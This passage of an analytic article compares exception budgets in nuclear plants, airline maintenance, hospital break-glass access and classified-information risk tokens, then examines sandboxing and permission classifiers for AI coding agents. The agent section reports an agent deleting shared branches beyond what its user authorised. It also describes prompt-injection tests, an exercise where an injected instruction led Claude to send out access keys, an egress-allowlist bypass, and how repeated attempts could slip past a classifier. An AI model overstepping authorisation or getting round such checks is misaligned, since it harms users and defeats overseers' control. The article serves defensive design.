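| Added by one outage under a one-time change, with offsetting measures | 10 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Added by one outage under a risk-informed completion time | 10 in a million | 1 in a million |
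| Point at which the operator must take measures to manage the risk | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| Frequency above which the operator may not enter a configuration voluntarily | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Yearly increase from the whole programme | 10 in a million per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Total frequency for the plant | 100 in a million per year | 10 in a million per year |

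In the pump example, the added risk reaches the threshold for extra measures after about 4.6 days. If the operator expects to pass that threshold during planned work, it must take those measures at the earliest appropriate time, perhaps by postponing other risky work or speeding up the repair.

The ban on voluntary entry is close to a ceiling, because an operator can't choose such a configuration however much of its risk allowance is unused. The operator also can't extend a completion time after losing a whole safety function. If both pumps are broken, for example, it can't use the programme at all.

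The NRC also requires a periodic review of accumulated risk, which counts the risk from running beyond the fixed completion times. If the pump is out for the full 30 days, the last 23 days add a risk of about 5 in a million. Two such outages in a year would total just over 10 in a million, exceeding the yearly guideline, although each is well within its own limit. This review is the closest thing in the programme to an exception budget, but it takes place after the fact, and the template doesn't describe an automatic block on the next extension when the yearly total is too high.

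The programme is now common in the United States. The NRC has reported applications covering 71 reactor units, with 62 approved and 9 under review.

### The minimum equipment list

Airlines have a similar problem but solve it with less mathematics. US rules require all equipment installed on an aircraft to work at the time of flight. A minimum equipment list allows exceptions, as NATA (2024), an American aviation trade association, explains. It names the items that may be broken on a particular aircraft and any procedures the crew or mechanics must follow. If a broken item matters to airworthiness and isn't covered, the aircraft stays on the ground until somebody fixes the item, so the list is an allowlist of faults.

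The manufacturer produces a master list for the aircraft type, and the regulator approves it during certification. Each airline then writes its own list to suit its equipment and routes. This list can be stricter than the master list but not looser. Some private operators do not have to write their own list. *N 8900.748* (2025), a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration, includes a sample authorisation that lets them use the master list with their own procedures document.

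When a pilot or mechanic finds a fault that the list permits, the airline can defer the repair for as long as the faulty item's repair category allows.

- Category A has no common interval. The remarks beside the item give the limit, which may be a number of days, flights or flying hours.
- Category B allows three consecutive calendar days.
- Category C allows ten consecutive calendar days.
- Category D allows 120 consecutive calendar days and is mainly for items the aircraft can easily do without.

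The day of discovery doesn't count toward the repair limit for categories B to D. If a mechanic finds a category B fault on Monday, the airline has until the end of Thursday to repair it. For category A, a limit in flights or flying hours starts with the next flight, while a limit in flight days starts on the flight day after discovery (Bentley, 2017).

The exception has conditions besides the time limit. The list may require a mechanic to disconnect the item and put a placard in the cockpit, or forbid the pilots to fly in icing conditions. It may also require a second unit of the same type to be working. If the airline can't meet a condition, it can't use the deferral, even if the time limit hasn't expired.

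### Who can extend a deferral

In the United States, the FAA can authorise an airline to extend category B and C deferrals itself, as long as the airline tells the agency within 24 hours. The airline can't extend category A or D deferrals in this way. European Union rules allow one extension of a category B, C or D interval under a procedure that the national authority has approved. The extension can't be longer than the original interval, so a ten-day deferral can last at most twenty days.

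This differs from the reactor programme, in which the operator can extend its own deadline for as long as the calculation allows, up to 30 days. An airline doesn't have to show that the extra days add little risk, but it must tell someone outside the company, so the regulator can notice if an airline keeps asking for more time.

Whether an aircraft can fly with several deferred faults is mostly a matter of judgement. The FAA expects the airline to consider how the faults affect one another and how much work they add for the crew, and the captain can refuse the aircraft. Two minor faults may matter more together than either does alone, for example if one disables an automatic system and the other makes the manual alternative harder to use. But the categories don't add faults together, so an aircraft with five category C faults has five separate ten-day limits.

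### Calculated limits and fixed categories compared

A calculated limit can reflect the plant's condition that day, so it is longer when everything else works and shorter when something else fails. A fixed category gives the same interval whatever else is broken, and category C's ten days may be too long for some items and too short for others.

Fixed periods are much easier to check, though. An inspector needs only the date of discovery and a calendar. To check a calculated limit, the inspector has to know whether the risk model matches the plant, whether the crew entered every broken item, and whether the software calculated the limit correctly. The NRC's guide recommends standard completion times because they simplify scheduling, monitoring and auditing.

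An operator under pressure to keep running also has an incentive to adjust a calculation, and a small change to one assumption could allow several more days of operation. The NRC therefore requires operators to use risk methods it has accepted and to get approval before using others. In November 2016 it suspended its approval of an earlier version of the programme's model specifications after reviews of individual plants raised concerns. The industry submitted a revised version in July 2018.

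NRC inspectors check the operators' calculations. An NRC inspection procedure from April 2026 treats a fault in a maintenance risk assessment as minor if it did not lead the operator to underestimate the risk. The fault is also minor if a correct assessment would have neither put the plant in a higher risk category nor called for more protective measures.

The reactor programme combines both approaches. It sets a fixed initial time limit, which a calculation can extend to at most 30 days. This seems a sensible compromise, because most repairs finish within the initial limit without needing the calculation, and the 30-day limit still holds if the model is wrong.

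### When the permitted time becomes the normal time

One objection to all these limits is that people will use whatever time they have. An airline with ten days to repair a fault may not order the part until day eight, and a reactor operator given a longer completion time may plan longer jobs. If the average pump outage grows from two days to four, the yearly risk from those outages doubles, even though each outage in the earlier example would still meet the one-in-a-million limit.

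The NRC's guide partly supports this objection. According to the guide, operators often ask for longer completion times to do preventive maintenance while the reactor is running. Time meant for unexpected failures then becomes part of the normal schedule. This may still be worthwhile, because good maintenance prevents failures and some work is riskier during a shutdown. But a longer limit can change how often people use the exception as well as how long each use lasts.

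The effect is hard to predict because records of past repairs show only how long crews took under the old limit, so analysts have to guess how long they will take under the new one. The guide tells them to assume failures and repair outages will be as frequent as before. It suggests this may slightly overstate the risk, because better maintenance could make failures rarer.

The NRC's main reply is the Maintenance Rule, which requires operators to monitor their equipment's performance. If an item falls short of its performance criteria, the operator must consider whether an earlier change to its completion time contributed. The remedy may be to shorten the completion time or set a stricter internal limit. This is reasonable but slow, because performance has to get worse before anyone reconsiders the limit.

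European aviation rules address the objection more directly by barring airlines from using extensions as a normal way of managing repairs. An airline may extend a deferral only when events beyond its control have prevented the repair, and it must have a plan to fix the item at the earliest opportunity. People can dispute whether an event was beyond the airline's control, but a regulator can at least compare the stated reasons with the airline's record.

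Deferring a repair can also hide a fault that nobody has understood. On 20 August 2008, Spanair flight 5022 crashed on take-off from Madrid, killing 154 people. The crew had earlier returned to the stand because the heater on an outside temperature probe, which should work only in flight, was running on the ground. A mechanic disconnected the heater's power, since the minimum equipment list allowed the aircraft to fly with the heater off if the crew avoided icing conditions. The pilots then tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, which give the wings extra lift at low speed, and the warning that should have alerted them didn't sound.

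One relay controlled both the heater and the take-off warning. The heater fault had appeared several times in the preceding days and may have been a sign that the relay was failing, although investigators couldn't establish that this was why the warning did not sound. The airline's staff had dealt with a recurring symptom without finding its cause, rather than repeatedly extending one deferral. The time limit on the heater did not protect against that failure to find the cause.

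The FAA's *N 8900.586* (2021) later told the agency's inspectors to give operators guidance on the extra maintenance needed when they disable equipment under a minimum equipment list. The repair category still set the time limit. This division is useful because how long an aircraft can fly without a heater is a separate question from what else may stop working when a mechanic disconnects it.

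## Emergency access and risk budgets for human users

When an airline repairs a deferred fault, the aircraft returns to full working order and the exception ends. Ending someone's access to a medical record doesn't erase what they have already learned from it, so a time limit only prevents further reading.

Hospitals commonly let staff open a closed record by giving a reason, then check afterwards whether the reason was good. Several groups of researchers, some of them working for the US defence department, proposed giving each person a limited risk budget and deducting from it for each risky access. These budgets are known mainly from proposals and one prototype.

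### Breaking the glass in a hospital

Many hospitals use role-based access control, which gives staff permissions based on their job. A nurse on the heart ward, for example, might be able to open only the records of patients on that ward. If a patient collapses in a corridor and the nearest nurse works on another ward, that nurse needs the record at once. The nurse enters a reason, and the system opens the record and logs the event for later review. People call this "break-glass" access, after fire alarms behind a glass pane that anyone can break in an emergency, but not without others noticing.

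The grant has a reason, a scope and a named holder, but nobody has to approve it, and in its basic form it doesn't limit how often someone can use it. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains why hospitals accept this. Care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules, and in a crisis access to information matters more than privacy, because wrongly denying access to a record could cost a life.

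Emergency access becomes a problem when people use it routinely. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient record system and found that staff used its exception mechanisms too often and too widely for that use to count as exceptional. The spread matters as much as the frequency, because widespread use suggests that the roles themselves didn't match the work. If a few night-shift doctors had accounted for most of this use, the hospital could have adjusted their permissions.

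The study covered a single system designed to use exceptions extensively, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere. A hospital with roles that granted broader access would log fewer exceptions without protecting privacy any better. But the study does show that asking for a reason isn't enough to keep exceptions rare.

### Why reviewers fall behind

Break-glass access relies on review, which takes time. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a student thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, simulated the problem in a fictional hospital. It concluded that a large hospital could not check every extension of access rights, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

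Suppose, using invented but modest numbers, that 5,000 hospital staff each open two records a day by the exception route, and that a reviewer needs three minutes to judge each opening. Reviewing all 10,000 daily openings would take 500 hours, a full day's work for about 67 people. Two reviewers could check a random 3%. But if one opening in a thousand is improper, there would be ten improper openings a day, and the sample would include only about one every three days, leaving the rest unexamined.

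The three-minute estimate may also be too low. If the form offers "needed for treatment" as a reason, a nurse treating the patient and a curious neighbour can both choose it. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to find out where the patient was, who was on duty and what care the patient received.

More reviewers would help, but reducing the number of exceptions would probably help more. The 2009 thesis argues for fitting access to the care process, using information the hospital already holds. For example, a referral to the kidney clinic could open the patient's record to the clinic's staff, so they would not need to break the glass. The student thesis compares role-based access with "decision-based" access control, and predicts that switching to the latter would reduce the audit problem and save the time health workers spend unblocking records. Both proposals would fit default access more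 closely to the work, so that an exception would again indicate something unusual.

The 2009 thesis also explored putting patients in charge of their own records. Its usability study found that the main difficulty was keeping patients informed about the consequences of sharing.

### A token for the risk of a leak

Intelligence agencies had the opposite complaint, that rigid rules kept people from information they needed. In December 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, proposed replacing the system of classified documents and security clearances. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel found that some military users avoided the system altogether by treating drone imagery from Iraq as unclassified and protecting it with improvised procedures. Others underclassified documents to make them easier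 to carry between meetings.

JASON proposed deciding how many secrets the nation could tolerate losing in a year, then sharing information until the expected losses reached that number. The number had to be above zero, since "all operations entail some nonzero risk". This reverses the usual aim of access control, which is to minimize risk. Staying below the limit is wasteful, because somebody probably went without information that the agency could have shared within it.

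JASON proposed measuring risk in tokens. One token stood for the risk of giving an average person with Secret clearance on-screen access to one document for one day, and riskier access would require more tokens. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the panel distinguished "soft access", a single display on a secure terminal, from "hard access", a paper copy that the reader can carry away. Requiring more tokens for hard access would give people a reason to read on the screen, which a conventional clearance doesn't do because it makes no distinction between the two.

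In principle the tolerable loss determines the number of tokens. If one token represents a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a document and an agency can tolerate five losses a year, it can issue

5 ÷ (1/100,000) = 500,000 tokens.

If the tokens are divided equally among 2,000 staff, each person gets 250. If a paper copy uses 20 tokens, one person can print 12 documents a year and, with the remaining 10 tokens, read ten others on screen for a day.

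The approach depends on the 1 in 100,000 figure, but JASON gave no mathematical way to estimate it. A team from IBM and the US Department of Defense tried to develop one.

### Fuzzy multi-level security

Multi-level security gives each document a sensitivity level and each person a clearance level. A person may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its sensitivity and they belong to all its categories, which are subject areas such as a particular weapon or company. The answer is always yes or no. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, replaced it with an estimate:

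risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorised disclosure.

The probability combines two ways a secret can leak. *P*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that the reader gives in to temptation and leaks it. *P*<sub>2</sub> is the chance that the reader leaks it by accident, minus the chance the organisation accepts because the reader needs the information. The combined probability is *P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>2</sub>, the chance that at least one of two independent events happens.

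For *P*<sub>1</sub>, the researchers first calculate a temptation index. With their example settings and levels from 1 to 10, it is

temptation = 10<sup>(sensitivity − clearance)</sup> ÷ (11 − sensitivity),

and an S-shaped curve turns it into a probability, *P*<sub>1</sub> = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>3 − temptation</sup>). The value of a document rises tenfold with each level. For a reader with clearance 5 and no risk of an accidental slip, the figures are as follows.

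| Document's sensitivity | Temptation | Probability of a leak | Value | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 5.6% | 100,000 | about 5,600 |
| 6 | 2 | 27% | 1,000,000 | about 269,000 |
| 7 | 25 | almost 100% | 10,000,000 | about 10,000,000 |

The system decides whether to allow access by comparing the estimated risk with two boundaries. It allows access without charge below the soft boundary and refuses access above the hard boundary. In between, it can allow access with precautions, such as closer auditing or a charge against the reader's "line of risk credit". The charge is the amount by which the risk exceeds the soft boundary.

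Suppose the soft boundary is 10,000, the hard boundary is 1,000,000 and the reader has a credit line of 1,000,000. The reader can open the level 5 document without using any credit. Each level 6 document uses about 259,000, so the credit line covers three of them. The reader can't open the level 7 document, however much credit is left.

Cheng and colleagues use the example of a brokerage to show why this might be useful. A fund manager occasionally needs detailed information about one company before placing a large bet. Under the old rules, the firm could give the manager access to every company's secrets or to none. With risk credit, the manager can use credit to see one company's details, and the firm can see who looked and how much risk they took. The firm can also adjust the limits to allow more access during a market crisis and less in quiet times.

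They claim that the organisation's total risk always stays below the sum of all the credit lines. That isn't true if access below the soft boundary uses no credit. In the example, 1,000 such readings of level 5 documents add about 5.6 million units of risk, more than five times the reader's credit. The team's prototype avoids this by deducting the whole risk of each answer, including any part below the soft boundary.

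The prototype ran in System S, an experimental IBM system for analysing large flows of data. A user typed a question and the most risk they were willing to spend on it. The system offered several ways of answering, each with its risk, and deducted the risk of the one the user chose. If the answer was above the user's clearance, the system made a copy with a unique label. The user could open that copy but no other material at the same level.

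What the paper calls an experiment tested whether engineers could build such a system. The paper does not report a trial of how people would use their credit.

### Buying and selling risk

With fixed credit lines, one analyst may have unused risk credit after a quiet year while a colleague runs out in March. Cheng and colleagues therefore sketched a market in which the organisation issues a fixed number of risk units and staff trade them for an internal currency, which moves risk between people without raising the total. Staff earn the currency by contributing to the organisation's work, and it should have real value to them, perhaps through their pay. An analyst who expects a file to be unusually useful buys units, and one with no promising leads sells them.

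*Trading in risk* (2008) took this further by proposing that markets help determine how much risk an organisation should tolerate, as well as where to take it. A market can reveal how much staff would bid for more access, but because staff don't bear all the harm from a leak, their bids alone can't show how much risk is worth taking.

A spy inside the agency might also outbid everyone, since a secret may be worth more to a foreign government than to any honest analyst. The organisation could check the trading records for people who pay more than their work seems to justify, but this helps only if someone checks before the spy passes on the secret.

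An earlier system, *MarketNet*, used prices to defend against outside attackers. The owners of a computer system set prices for its resources and gave clients budgets, which put a measurable limit on what an attacker could do.

### Charging insiders for exceptions

Most of these designs assume that staff don't feel the consequences of the risks they take. Camp, in *Hardening the Network from the Friend Within*, argues that the most dangerous insider on a network may be the one with the least malicious intent. People open infected attachments or keep collecting access rights because they don't see the risk and their employer bears at least part of it. Camp and three co-authors proposed budget-based access control in 2010 to make that risk visible. As *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes it, each employee got a periodic risk budget, and the amount deducted for an exceptional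 access depended on how risky the access was and on the employee's own risk score.

Budget-aware role-based access control, which Salim, Reid and colleagues published in 2013, also charged staff for each permission they used in ordinary work. The price was higher when they worked through a powerful role, so the cheapest way to do a job was usually the one with the least privilege. Going beyond one's role multiplied the price. The multiplier was infinite if the action would break separation of duty, the rule that stops one person from, for example, both creating and approving a payment.

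For example, an accounts clerk might have a risk budget of 100 points a week (all figures here are invented). Forty look-ups would use 40 points through the clerk's role but 120, more than the whole budget, through a manager's. Opening a supplier's bank details as an exception might use 20 points, four times the normal 5. A clerk who did the look-ups through the clerk's role would have 60 points left, enough for three such exceptions.

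The schemes differed in how people got more budget and in what happened when they had none.

| Scheme | What it charged for | How the budget refilled | When it ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON tokens (2004) | Each access, by its risk, form and duration | Yearly, as a suggestion | The person asked a manager for more |
| Fuzzy multi-level security (2007) | Risk above the soft boundary | At intervals, with the credit line adjusted for results | No further charged access until the credit was renewed |
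| Risk market (2007–2008) | Risk above the soft boundary | At intervals, or by purchase | The person bought more |
| Budget-based access control (2010) | Exceptional access | Reset each period | The organisation punished the person |
| Budget-aware role-based access control (2013) | Each use of a permission and each step beyond the role | Each round | The system flagged the person for audit |

The 2010 and 2013 schemes rely partly on users' fear of punishment or an audit, which gives them a reason to be careful long before the budget is empty. The threat is much less of a deterrent to an employee who plans to resign next week, and it does not deter a thief with a stolen password.

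### Would people spend the budget well?

One early objection was that budgets would discourage people from looking at things they ought to see. Three of the four people behind the 2010 scheme co-wrote a later paper that raised it. Suppose reading a file would be worth 50 points to an agency and carries 10 points of risk, so the agency wants the analyst to read it. If all 10 points come out of the analyst's budget but the analyst gets only 5 points of credit for the result, the analyst does better to leave the file closed. Staff take too much risk when only the employer bears the consequences, but charging them for risk without rewarding them for the benefit to the employer makes them take too little.

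Cheng and colleagues proposed that managers compare what each person delivered with the risk they had used, and give better rewards, and perhaps more credit, to those with the best return. This is reasonable for a fund manager, whose profits appear in the accounts, but much harder to apply to an intelligence analyst, whose job includes checking leads that turn out to be nothing. In a hospital it would be dangerous, because a doctor who is low on points might hesitate over an unconscious patient. JASON proposed letting people ask a manager for more, which avoids a flat refusal but takes time that the patient may not have.

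People may also waste a budget that is about to expire. An analyst with 120 JASON tokens left in December has good reason to print six files that might be useful in January. The designers of the 2013 scheme worried about this but expected staff to save their points anyway, because someone who ran out quickly was more likely to face an audit. The risk of an audit may discourage spending early in a round, but it does little to prevent waste on the last day, when a new budget is hours away. Letting unused points carry over would remove the reason to waste them, but people could then save up for one very risky access.

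The hardest practical problem was probably deciding how much of the risk budget each task should use, which the 2013 designers found to be a barrier. Cheng and colleagues had argued that rough estimates were enough, since agencies already sort documents by the damage a leak would cause, and every access rule is a guess about the future. They required only that riskier access get a higher probability, and they expected organisations to adjust the numbers with experience.

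This answer works for ranking but not for the cap, which depends on the actual amounts. If paper copies use more of the budget than screen displays, people have a reason to choose the screen even if both amounts are wrong. But with the example settings, the most trusted reader has a 4.7% chance, or about one in 21, of leaking the least sensitive document at each reading. No agency could function if that were true. If the real chance were a thousand times smaller, a budget based on the 4.7% figure would forbid much harmless access.

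The prices are also based on inconsistent classifications. Leonard, an official who responded to the JASON proposal in The Washington Times, pointed out that the rules specify only what agencies may classify, not what they must, and that each agency bases its own guidance on them. Two agencies could therefore classify the same document one level apart, which would change its value tenfold in Cheng and colleagues' example.

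Even accurate prices have drawbacks. The 2013 designers noted that a high price can reveal that a resource is important, and they worried that budget decisions would burden staff. JASON had wanted people to receive tokens with as little disruption as possible, but someone still has to decide whether each access is worth its price.

If a system is too burdensome, people go around it, as the drone operators did. In *Laissez-Faire Access Control*, Schneier draws on Dartmouth research that found it better to let people take the access they need and audit the results. He also discusses a paper's argument that people who can't share files through a system will find other ways, usually with worse security and no audit trail. Break-glass access follows the same advice, but the hospital logs show its weakness: audits have to keep pace with access. A budget could help them do so without ever refusing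 a doctor, if the hospital used unusually high exception counts to decide whose access to review. The hospital would first have to fix the roles, though, because otherwise many staff would quickly exceed their budgets.

### From prototype to patent

There is little public evidence that any organisation ever used one of these schemes for everyday access control. IBM's prototype is the closest to a working example. IBM applied for a patent in 2013 and later received it as *Risk Adaptive Information Flow Based Access Control* by Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2017). The patent shows that IBM thought the idea worth protecting, but it isn't evidence that anyone used it.

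Part of the reason may be that the proposals dealt more with mathematics and incentives than with the institutions that would have to change. Secrecy News noted that JASON hadn't considered how the existing classification system serves agencies' political and bureaucratic interests, or what would stand in the way of replacing it. An official who approves a token budget has to state in advance how many secrets the agency expects to lose, and few would want to sign that. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* revives the idea for AI agents, partly because software doesn't tire of weighing how much of a budget each action would use.

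## Sandboxed coding agents and the exceptions made for them

Hospital staff overused emergency access when their ordinary permissions didn't fit the work. The same problem comes up more often with coding agents, which have to edit files, run commands and download packages all day. If every step needs an exception, a developer may have to judge dozens or hundreds a day, usually while trying to concentrate on something else.

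*How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits the damage agents can do in three working products, and it is unusually frank about what failed. It distinguishes supervision, in which a person or a program reviews each action, from containment, which limits what the agent can reach, whatever it tries to do.

### Three designs

The claude.ai chat service can write and run code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, a closed environment whose files last only for the session. The agent can't reach the user's computer, so the container mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another. The user doesn't approve commands, and presumably only Anthropic can loosen the container's restrictions.

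Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the developer's machine because it needs the developer's files, command line and network. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or going online. Anthropic later added a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. Commands inside it can read files and write to the project folder, but cannot use the network by default. The user can grant an exception when prompted, unless an administrator has disabled that option. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a managed setting that blocks every unlisted address without asking, and another that stops commands from running outside the sandbox after they fail inside it.

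Cowork is for office work, and its typical user can't be expected to judge a shell command. Its first version ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user chose a folder to mount in it and could make the folder read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. The agent couldn't see the user's other files, and passwords and keys never entered the virtual machine. The user could also add connectors to other services, and a company's administrators could limit which folders were available. These settings all determined the agent's baseline permissions, and nobody could grant an exception for a particular command while the agent was working.

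### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts. This figure doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes. Most requests were probably harmless, and a careful reviewer might have approved nearly as many. By August 2026 the rate had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Users are more likely to want changes to a plan than to a single command, but the gap still suggests that they read some requests much more closely than others.

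An experiment in the same article gives better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so people may do better on real projects, but that probably doesn't explain the decline within a session.

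Some people avoid the prompts by making their exceptions permanent, which gives the agent standing access. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly the same. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

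The sandbox was Anthropic's first remedy. The company's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that it reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The figure doesn't show that developers gave the remaining prompts more attention or that the sandbox prevented any harm, and developers at other companies may work differently. But the approach is sound because it fits the baseline permissions to the work, as the Norwegian researchers wanted hospitals to do.

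The sandbox has to restrict file access as well as outbound network traffic, because an agent that can write anywhere could change the system and give itself network access. In mid-2026, sandboxed commands could still by default read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless someone blocked those folders. The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Anthropic warns that built-in file tools, tool servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) run directly on the user's machine.

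A permission check can only block actions that happen after it starts running. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so code chosen by the project's author could run before the user had agreed to it. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading those settings.

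### A classifier that grants exceptions

Anthropic's second remedy, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), was auto mode, in which a separate model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Tools that only read don't need the model's approval. Neither do edits inside the project folder, because developers can review and undo them with version control. The user's own narrow rules still apply, but auto mode sets aside broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.

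Everything else goes to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool outputs either, because prompt injection usually arrives in them. A separate program scans incoming content and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

The classifier works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second pass reasons about the actions the first one flagged. This cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%, but it also let more of the dangerous actions through.

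Anthropic tested this on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In one such incident, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code), and it deleted branches from the shared server. The first pass missed 6.6% of such actions and the full process missed 17%, so the full process caught about 83%. With only 52 cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

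In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, if a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed change, the classifier may count that request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which goes beyond what the user authorised.

Auto mode also limits repeated refusals. In the March design, three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, stopped the agent and brought in the user. If no user was present, the run ended. Harmless work should rarely reach the limit of twenty, because a 0.4% error rate would produce twenty mistaken blocks in about 5,000 checked actions.

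This limit counts refusals, so it isn't an exception budget. The classifier can approve any number of actions without reaching it. The limit also offers only limited protection against an agent that keeps trying. If each overeager attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of the first three would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts aren't independent, since the classifier may well block the same action every time, but they come closer to being independent when the agent tries a new route after each refusal.

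By late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a weaker rule for unattended runs. The blocked action still doesn't run, but reaching the limit no longer ends the session, so the agent can try other things. When a user is present, the agent still has to stop and ask. Nobody can change either number.

### How good the evidence for auto mode is

Auto mode has become the normal way to run Claude Code. It began as a research preview in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records its general release on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. The November documentation lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan, although organisations set up for US health-privacy rules still start with manual approval. Unattended runs also start in manual mode, where the system refuses any call that needs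 approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

Anthropic justified the change mainly by comparing auto mode with people's own decisions. In the study of 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded these sessions. They weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so part of the difference may reflect who chose which mode and for what work.

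Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The programmer Willison called these "big claims" and said he would love to believe them. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so an attacker who adapted to the newer ones might do better. Also, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even with permission checks off, so the test could barely measure what auto mode adds.

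The same test also covered automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. The reviewed mode presumably kept its sandbox as well, so the drop is probably not due to the reviewer alone. OpenAI had also released a newer version before Anthropic published the result.

Auto mode did worse than the research systems in the leakage test by Sharma and colleagues, but that test also counted harmless reads, which auto mode allows by design. The result shows that auto mode is far from least privilege, but not that it often permits serious harm.

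A classifier of this type is also poorly suited to stopping attacks in which the user is tricked into supplying the malicious instruction. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send out access keys. Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. Because the instruction came from the user, defences based on the user's intent had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and egress would have stopped the attack.

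### What an allowlist entry lets through

Limits on egress can still let data out through an approved address, as Anthropic discovered in Cowork. The virtual machine could contact only the addresses on an allowlist, which included Anthropic's own service because Cowork can't work without it. But that service also accepts file uploads from every Anthropic customer, and an outsider reported that files could be sent through it to an account other than the user's. The filter allowed such uploads because the address was on the list. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards requests to the service only if they carry that session's own token.

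Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a set of safe destinations. It now regards each entry as a grant of capability that covers every function reachable at that address. The people who approved this entry had one use in mind, but the filter could not distinguish that use from the others. The banking agent in the first section had the same problem with its payment tool.

The number of allowlist entries is a poor unit for an exception budget, because a single entry for a large code-hosting site could open more routes out of the sandbox than twenty entries for single-purpose addresses. Anthropic's sandbox documentation warns about broad domains for this reason. An entry can also come to permit more after it is approved, because whoever runs the remote service can add functions to it at any time. Giving the entry an expiry date would at least force someone to review it.

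Anthropic could narrow its allowlist entry because it runs both the agent and the service. A company that allows a supplier's website may not know everything the site can do, and the supplier may offer no way to allow only some requests.

### A virtual machine with no way to grant exceptions

Claude Code has a privileged program outside its sandbox that decides, for each command, whether to apply the sandbox's restrictions. An injected instruction or a tired user's approval can lead that program to run a command without them. The first version of Cowork had no such program. The agent itself ran inside the virtual machine along with the code it wrote, and no component had the authority to grant an exception, even if an attacker took control of the agent.

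The design failed because Cowork didn't work at all if the virtual machine didn't start, and the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the agent outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside. It also moved out locally installed tool servers, which had been hard to audit, broke when the virtual machine's software changed, and sometimes needed to reach programs on the user's computer.

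Anthropic says that moving the agent had minimal security impact, since the virtual machine still restricts any code the agent runs. This may slightly understate the impact. By Anthropic's description, the agent's own file access and web requests in the desktop version now go through a permission system in the application, which replaces the virtual machine's boundary for those actions. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software held up, while the parts Anthropic had built itself, such as the egress filter, failed.

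Isolation also hid the agent's activity from companies' security teams. These teams often install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. The software treated Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and couldn't inspect anything inside it. Anthropic mitigated this by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admits isn't the same as live monitoring. A company might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker boundary that it can monitor, particularly if it has to prove to an auditor what happened on each machine.

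Anthropic has since changed Cowork again. According to its support pages, Cowork sessions now run on the company's servers by default, including the agent and its code. This brings Cowork closer to the claude.ai design.

### Codex's separate settings

OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for the boundary and the exceptions. *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, while the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask for approval. Network access is off by default.

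| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Never ask | The agent can only read files, and nobody can grant an exception during the run |
| Read-only | Ask on request | The agent asks before it edits files, runs commands or uses the network |
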